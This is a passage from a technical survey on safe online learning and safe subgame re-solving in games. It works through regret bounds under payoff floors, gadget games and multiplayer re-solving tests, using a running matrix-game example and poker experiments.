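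The algorithm in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) does this mixing explicitly, combining an ordinary learner's proposal with a strictly safe decision supplied in advance. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, describe the slack as an exploration budget. In one of their examples, a clinical trial, the known strategy is the best existing combination of treatments. When their algorithm finds a strategy that is almost certainly better than the known one, it explores from the new strategy instead, which enlarges the budget.

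In a game with a known side payoff matrix B, the player can find a safe starting strategy without experience by choosing the one with the best worst case. In the running example that is p = 1/3, which guarantees 2/3. With a floor of 0.65, the slack is 0.017, so the player can give an untested strategy a weight of 2.5 percent. A higher floor leaves less room for learning, so safety slows learning as well as lowering the final payoff. If the player knows of no safe strategy, some violation is unavoidable during learning, as Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024) point out.

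### A threshold on the total

A soft threshold allows such violations. Bernasconi and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no safe strategy to start from and keeps both the regret and the total excess over the cap to order √T. Rounds well under the cap do not offset rounds over it, so this bound is stricter than a cap on the average over all rounds.

The constants matter, however. Pocelli (2026), in *A Primal-Dual Approach for Online Learning in Constrained Tree-Form Sequential Decision Problems*, gives the bound on both quantities as

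4N · √(2T ln(2/δ)),

where N is the number of moves available to the player, summed over its information sets, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. A player in Kuhn poker has N = 12. With δ = 0.05, the bound still allows an average excess of 0.13 per round after a million rounds, on a scale where costs lie between 0 and 1. Bringing it down to 0.013 takes 100 million rounds. Actual violations may be much smaller, but a designer who needs a guarantee has only the bound.

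The bound also doesn't limit when the violations occur, and most are likely to occur early, when the player knows least. Such a bound may be acceptable for lost fares, which a transit system can make up later, but it is poorly suited to injuries.

The algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues solves a linear program in every round. Pocelli's thesis replaces this with a penalty on estimated violations, much as Constrained CFR does, except that the multiplier switches between zero and a fixed high value. The multiplier stays at zero until even an optimistic estimate shows a violation, so the method cannot meet a hard threshold. Pocelli says the method needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but the algorithm takes as input the largest margin by which any strategy can satisfy all the constraints, which a learner in an unknown environment wouldn't normally know.

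### An average floor against an adversary

These results assume an environment that doesn't react to the player. In 2009, Shie Mannor, John Tsitsiklis and Jia Yuan Yu studied learning against an adversary under a floor on a long-run average. They proved that, in general, no learner can match the natural benchmark, which is the best fixed strategy that would have met the floor against the adversary's actual moves.

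In the running example, suppose the average side payoff must be at least 0.65, and the opponent plays column 2 for 70,000 rounds and then column 1 for 30,000. In hindsight, the player should have chosen row 2 throughout, which gives an average side payoff of exactly 0.65 and an average main payoff of 0.40. But after the first 70,000 rounds of row 2, the player's average side payoff is only 0.50, and the player can't know that column 1 is coming or how long play will last.

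To keep its average at the floor, the player must choose row 1 in 30 percent of first-stage rounds, and it earns 0.40 per round in that stage. In the second stage it can choose row 1 at most 35 percent of the time, and earns 0.05 per round. It therefore earns an overall average of 0.295 per round instead of 0.40. Building up a reserve of side payoff in the first stage doesn't help, because the player gives up more main payoff than it can recover in the second.

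Mannor and colleagues showed that a learner can guarantee a weaker benchmark, the highest convex curve that never exceeds the original benchmark. When the opponent plays column 1 in 30 percent of rounds, this weaker benchmark is 0.25.

A worst-case floor avoids this problem because an ordinary learning algorithm can choose freely within the safe set and do nearly as well as the best strategy in it. This benchmark is weaker, but the player can approach it without ever breaking the floor in expectation.

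### Low regret with almost no risk

When the floor applies to the main payoff, a learner can come much closer to being both safe and profitable. A minimax strategy guarantees the value of the game, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm can fall short of it by an amount that grows with √T over T rounds. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) limit the expected shortfall to a constant while keeping regret against the best fixed strategy at roughly √T. The learner only needs to see the results of the moves it plays.

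Their algorithm plays a mixture of the minimax strategy and an ordinary learner's strategy. The learner starts with a weight of 1/R, where R is a bound on its regret. If the minimax strategy falls behind the best fixed strategy by more than 2R, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and restarts the learner.

The doubling keeps the total loss small. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner can lose at most 1 relative to the minimax strategy in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. A phase ends only when the learner has gained at least as much as it could have lost in that phase. If the fourth phase goes as badly as possible, the learner loses 8, but it has already gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so the net loss is at most 1. These figures are estimates from noisy data, and the guarantee holds in expectation.

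In the running example, the main payoff has a range of 3, so the player's expected total is never more than 3 below 0.2 times the number of rounds. The bound for safe policy selection keeps growing as play continues. Unlike a player who risks only gifts, this algorithm eventually moves to row 1 against an opponent who always plays column 1.

With the theorem's constants, however, each phase against that opponent lasts about 1,000 rounds in a 10,000-round match, and the learner takes over completely only after about 8,800 rounds. In a million-round match, it takes over after about 12 percent of the rounds.

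The method also needs a minimax strategy that plays every move with probability at least δ, because otherwise the player may never see what an unused move would earn. The regret bound grows as 1/δ. If the minimax strategy omits some moves, the player can ignore them, but then it can't use them to exploit an opponent. Müller and colleagues ignored such moves in Kuhn poker. Over 1,000 rounds, their algorithm did not lose money to the minimax strategy or to an ordinary learner. Against two flawed opponents it was cautious at first and then won about as fast as the ordinary learner, and against a third it did only slightly better than minimax play.

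The guarantee covers the total main payoff, not the payoff in each round. Late in a match, the player may be using a very exploitable strategy because earlier winnings can offset the potential losses. The guarantee does not cover the side payoff.

### Why re-solving part of a game can break a guarantee

Poker programs also change their strategies during play to improve them. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes how a program first computes a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. During play, it computes a better strategy for the part of the game it has reached, called a subgame.

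Recomputing a strategy partway through a game is harmless in chess, because the rest of the game depends only on the position on the board. In a game with hidden information, the player doesn't know the exact position, and the right strategy depends on how the opponent would have played to get there.

The running example becomes a game of this kind if the opponent chooses its column first and keeps it hidden. The player's decision is then the subgame. Suppose the blueprint is the equilibrium, and the player re-solves the subgame assuming that the opponent chose column 1 with probability 0.4. Under that assumption, every p earns 0.2, so the solver may return p = 1, which has an exploitability of 1.2. If the assumed probability is 0.41, p = 1 is the only correct answer. The calculation treats the opponent's earlier choice as fixed, but an opponent who expects the player to re-solve this way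 would choose column 2.

A gadget game, which Burch and colleagues introduced in 2014 for two-player zero-sum games, prevents this. The opponent's private situation is what it knows when the subgame begins, such as its cards or, here, its column. For each private situation, the program records the amount the opponent can expect under the blueprint. It then solves a modified subgame in which the opponent first sees its situation, then either collects the recorded amount or plays on.

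The player's best strategy in this game ensures that playing on is never better for the opponent than stopping. Such a strategy always exists, because the blueprint is one. The opponent then gains nothing by changing how it enters the subgame, so the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

The protection can also block improvements. Suppose the blueprint is a fair coin toss, p = 0.5, which earns the player 0.5 against column 1 and 0 against column 2. The new strategy must earn at least as much against each column, and only p = 0.5 does. The equilibrium strategy has a better worst case, but it earns only 0.2 against column 1, so the gadget rules it out.

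### Adaptation safety

A player who re-solves may also want to exploit a weak opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, by Ge and colleagues, calls a method adaptation-safe if its new strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint. Like prime-safety, this measures safety relative to the player's existing strategy rather than an equilibrium.

In their example, a rock-paper-scissors player has a blueprint that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it loses 1/4 per game on average. Switching to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 wins 1/4 against that opponent, and both strategies have the same worst case, an average loss of 1/4. In the running example, a player with the coin-toss blueprint could choose any p from 1/3 to 0.5.

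Ge and colleagues propose a method for searching during play that uses a model of the opponent only to estimate which private situations are likely. Within the subgame, it assumes that the opponent replies as well as possible. It looks for the strategy that most reduces the opponent's expected payoff, weighted by those estimates, without increasing the opponent's best payoff in any private situation. A wrong model can therefore reduce the gain but can't make the strategy more exploitable.

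These conditions are stricter than the definition of adaptation safety. If the player recomputes after the opponent has secretly chosen, the conditions allow only p = 0.5 in the running example. They would also forbid the switch in rock-paper-scissors, since it helps an opponent who has chosen paper. The search therefore satisfies adaptation safety, but in some games it can choose few of the strategies that the definition allows.

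### More than two players

Gadget games rely on one player's gain being the other's loss. With three players, value can move between the other two. Li and Huang therefore measure safety by the best-response gap, which is the most that any single player could gain by changing its own strategy. They prove that when one player re-solves a subgame, the gap rises by at most

A + Θ + ΣM + ε.

The four terms are

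- A, the payoff that the re-solving player could still have gained in the subgame under the blueprint
- Θ, a limit on how much the players' total payoff can change, which is zero if the total is constant
- ΣM, the sum of what each opponent could gain in the subgame, beyond its payoff under the blueprint, by replying as well as possible to the new strategy
- ε, the amount by which the new strategy falls short of the best reply in the subgame.

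One of the paper's examples shows why the sum has to include every opponent. The re-solving player switches to a move that takes 1 from the second player and gives 1 to the third. The second player could now gain 1 by changing its strategy, so the gap rises by 1. But the second player's M is zero, because it can do no better than it did before the switch. The sum accounts for the increase only because it includes the third player's M, which is 1.

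The theorem gives the player a test to run after re-solving, but doesn't guarantee beforehand that re-solving will be safe. If the bound is too high, the player keeps the blueprint. Li and Huang tried this in three-player poker with a tolerance of 0.02 antes, and called an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than that.

| Game | Re-solving method | Harmful updates | Updates that pass the test |
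|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best reply to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn | Gadget with corrected beliefs | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best reply to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc | Gadget with corrected beliefs | 2% | 87% |

No harmful update passed. The standard gadget does worse with three players than with two, partly because it weights an opponent's private situations incorrectly. The correct weights depend on how the third player would have acted, which the gadget does not account for.

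In six-player Kuhn poker, re-solving took 170 minutes and the test 27 seconds. An exact calculation of the gap for the whole game took about as long as the test, so the test saves no time in games this small. But the test uses only the subgame, so its running time stayed flat when Li and Huang enlarged the rest of the game, while the exact calculation took longer as the game grew.

The best-response gap is also not a floor on the re-solving player's payoff. In another of the paper's examples, a two-player game, the opponent can end the game at once, which gives the player −1, or continue and let the player choose between payoffs of 0 and 1. The blueprint chooses 0. Changing this to 1 raises the gap from 1 to 2, because the opponent now has more reason to end the game. But the player's worst case is −1 either way, so a player who cares only about its own worst case has no reason to reject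 the change. With more than two players, the test also allows for only one player deviating at a time, so it doesn't protect against two opponents who change their strategies together.

The theorem covers only subgames that the program searches to the end. Many programs stop earlier and estimate the remaining payoffs. Li and Huang describe extending the test to that case as the main open problem.

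### Staying close to a reference strategy

A player can also limit the damage by changing its strategy only a little. In Li and Huang's Kuhn experiments, moving a quarter of the way from the blueprint to the standard gadget's strategy cut the share of harmful updates from 29 to 2 percent.

A penalty for moving away from a reference strategy has a similar effect, and for a game with one move each the bound is easy to derive. Suppose the new strategy x maximises

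xᵀAy₀ − τ · D(x, x₀),

where x₀ is the reference, y₀ is a prediction of the opponent's strategy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let d be the amount of probability that has to move to turn x₀ into x, and let Δ_A and Δ_B be the ranges of the main and side payoffs.

1. Since x scores at least as well as x₀, τ · D can be no larger than the gain in predicted main payoff, which is at most Δ_A · d.
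2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives D ≥ 2d².
3. Together these give d ≤ Δ_A/(2τ).

Against any opponent, the main payoff can therefore fall by at most Δ_A²/(2τ) and the side payoff by at most Δ_A · Δ_B/(2τ). The same argument works for a longer game if D compares distributions over pure strategies.

Unlike a gadget game, this penalty protects the side payoff using only the range of B. If the reference strategy in the running example is p = 1/3, which guarantees a side payoff of 2/3, then τ = 90 is enough to keep a floor of 0.65. The bound is cautious. When the player expects column 1, the new strategy is p = 0.341, which guarantees 0.659. However, the penalty discourages harmless changes as much as dangerous ones.

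### Carrying the guarantee over to a side payoff

Gadget games, adaptation safety and Li and Huang's test all concern the main payoff, so they aren't enough to maintain a floor on a second payoff. Suppose the running example has an extra row with the same main payoffs as row 2 but a side payoff of 0 in both columns, and the blueprint plays row 1 with probability 0.4 and row 2 otherwise. Replacing row 2 with the new row changes no main payoff, so the gadget game allows it, but the guaranteed side payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.

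The rest of this section derives a remedy from the linear program for worst-case floors. In that program, the vector q records the lowest side payoff the opponent can bring about from each of its information sets onward. A solver could store these values with the blueprint and require that re-solving not lower any of them at the start of the subgame, whatever private information the opponent holds.

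Recomputing a subgame preserves the floor if the new strategy's worst-case values at the start of the subgame are no lower than the blueprint's. The worst case for the whole game comes from working backwards through the tree, adding up values where chance or the player's strategy decides and taking the lowest where the opponent decides. Neither operation can turn higher values at the start of the subgame into a lower value for the whole game, so if the blueprint guarantees θ, the new strategy does too. The blueprint always meets this requirement, so at least one strategy is always permitted.

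The re-solving program then has two sets of conditions, one for each payoff. As in the original linear program, the player in effect faces two separate opponents, and each can now stop and collect its own recorded value. Using a single gadget for the sum of the payoffs would not work, because a high main payoff could again make up for a low side payoff.

These conditions can be stricter than the floor requires. At p = 0.35 the side payoff against column 2 is 0.675, and re-solving would have to keep it there even though the floor is 0.65. A player could use this slack, but must divide it among the subgames in advance. Suppose chance leads to one of two subgames with equal probability, the blueprint has a side payoff of 0.70 in both, and the floor is 0.65. Lowering one payoff to 0.60 is safe if the other stays at 0.70. But a player who reasons this way in whichever subgame it reaches will get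 0.60 in both.

Other kinds of floor need different records. An own-strategy limit needs only one number per subgame, such as a patroller's chance of getting back to base under the old plan. If the patroller changes its route halfway through a shift, the new route must keep that chance at least as high. Rules that remove unsafe moves need no record, since the list of permitted moves doesn't depend on the rest of the strategy. A coupled floor is the hardest to preserve, because re-solving can change what the opponent wants to do, and the subgame may have no constrained equilibrium.

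A player could also re-solve by any method and check the result afterwards, as Li and Huang do. In a two-player game, one pass through the subgame finds the opponent strategy that does the most harm to the side payoff. If any value is below the recorded one, the player keeps the blueprint. With several opponents, a separate pass for each is not enough, because they may do more harm together than any of them could alone. It is safe to treat them as a single attacker who has all their knowledge, but this may reject many acceptable strategies. If the search stops before the end of the game, the estimates at the cut-off must never exceed the side payoff the player can guarantee from there.
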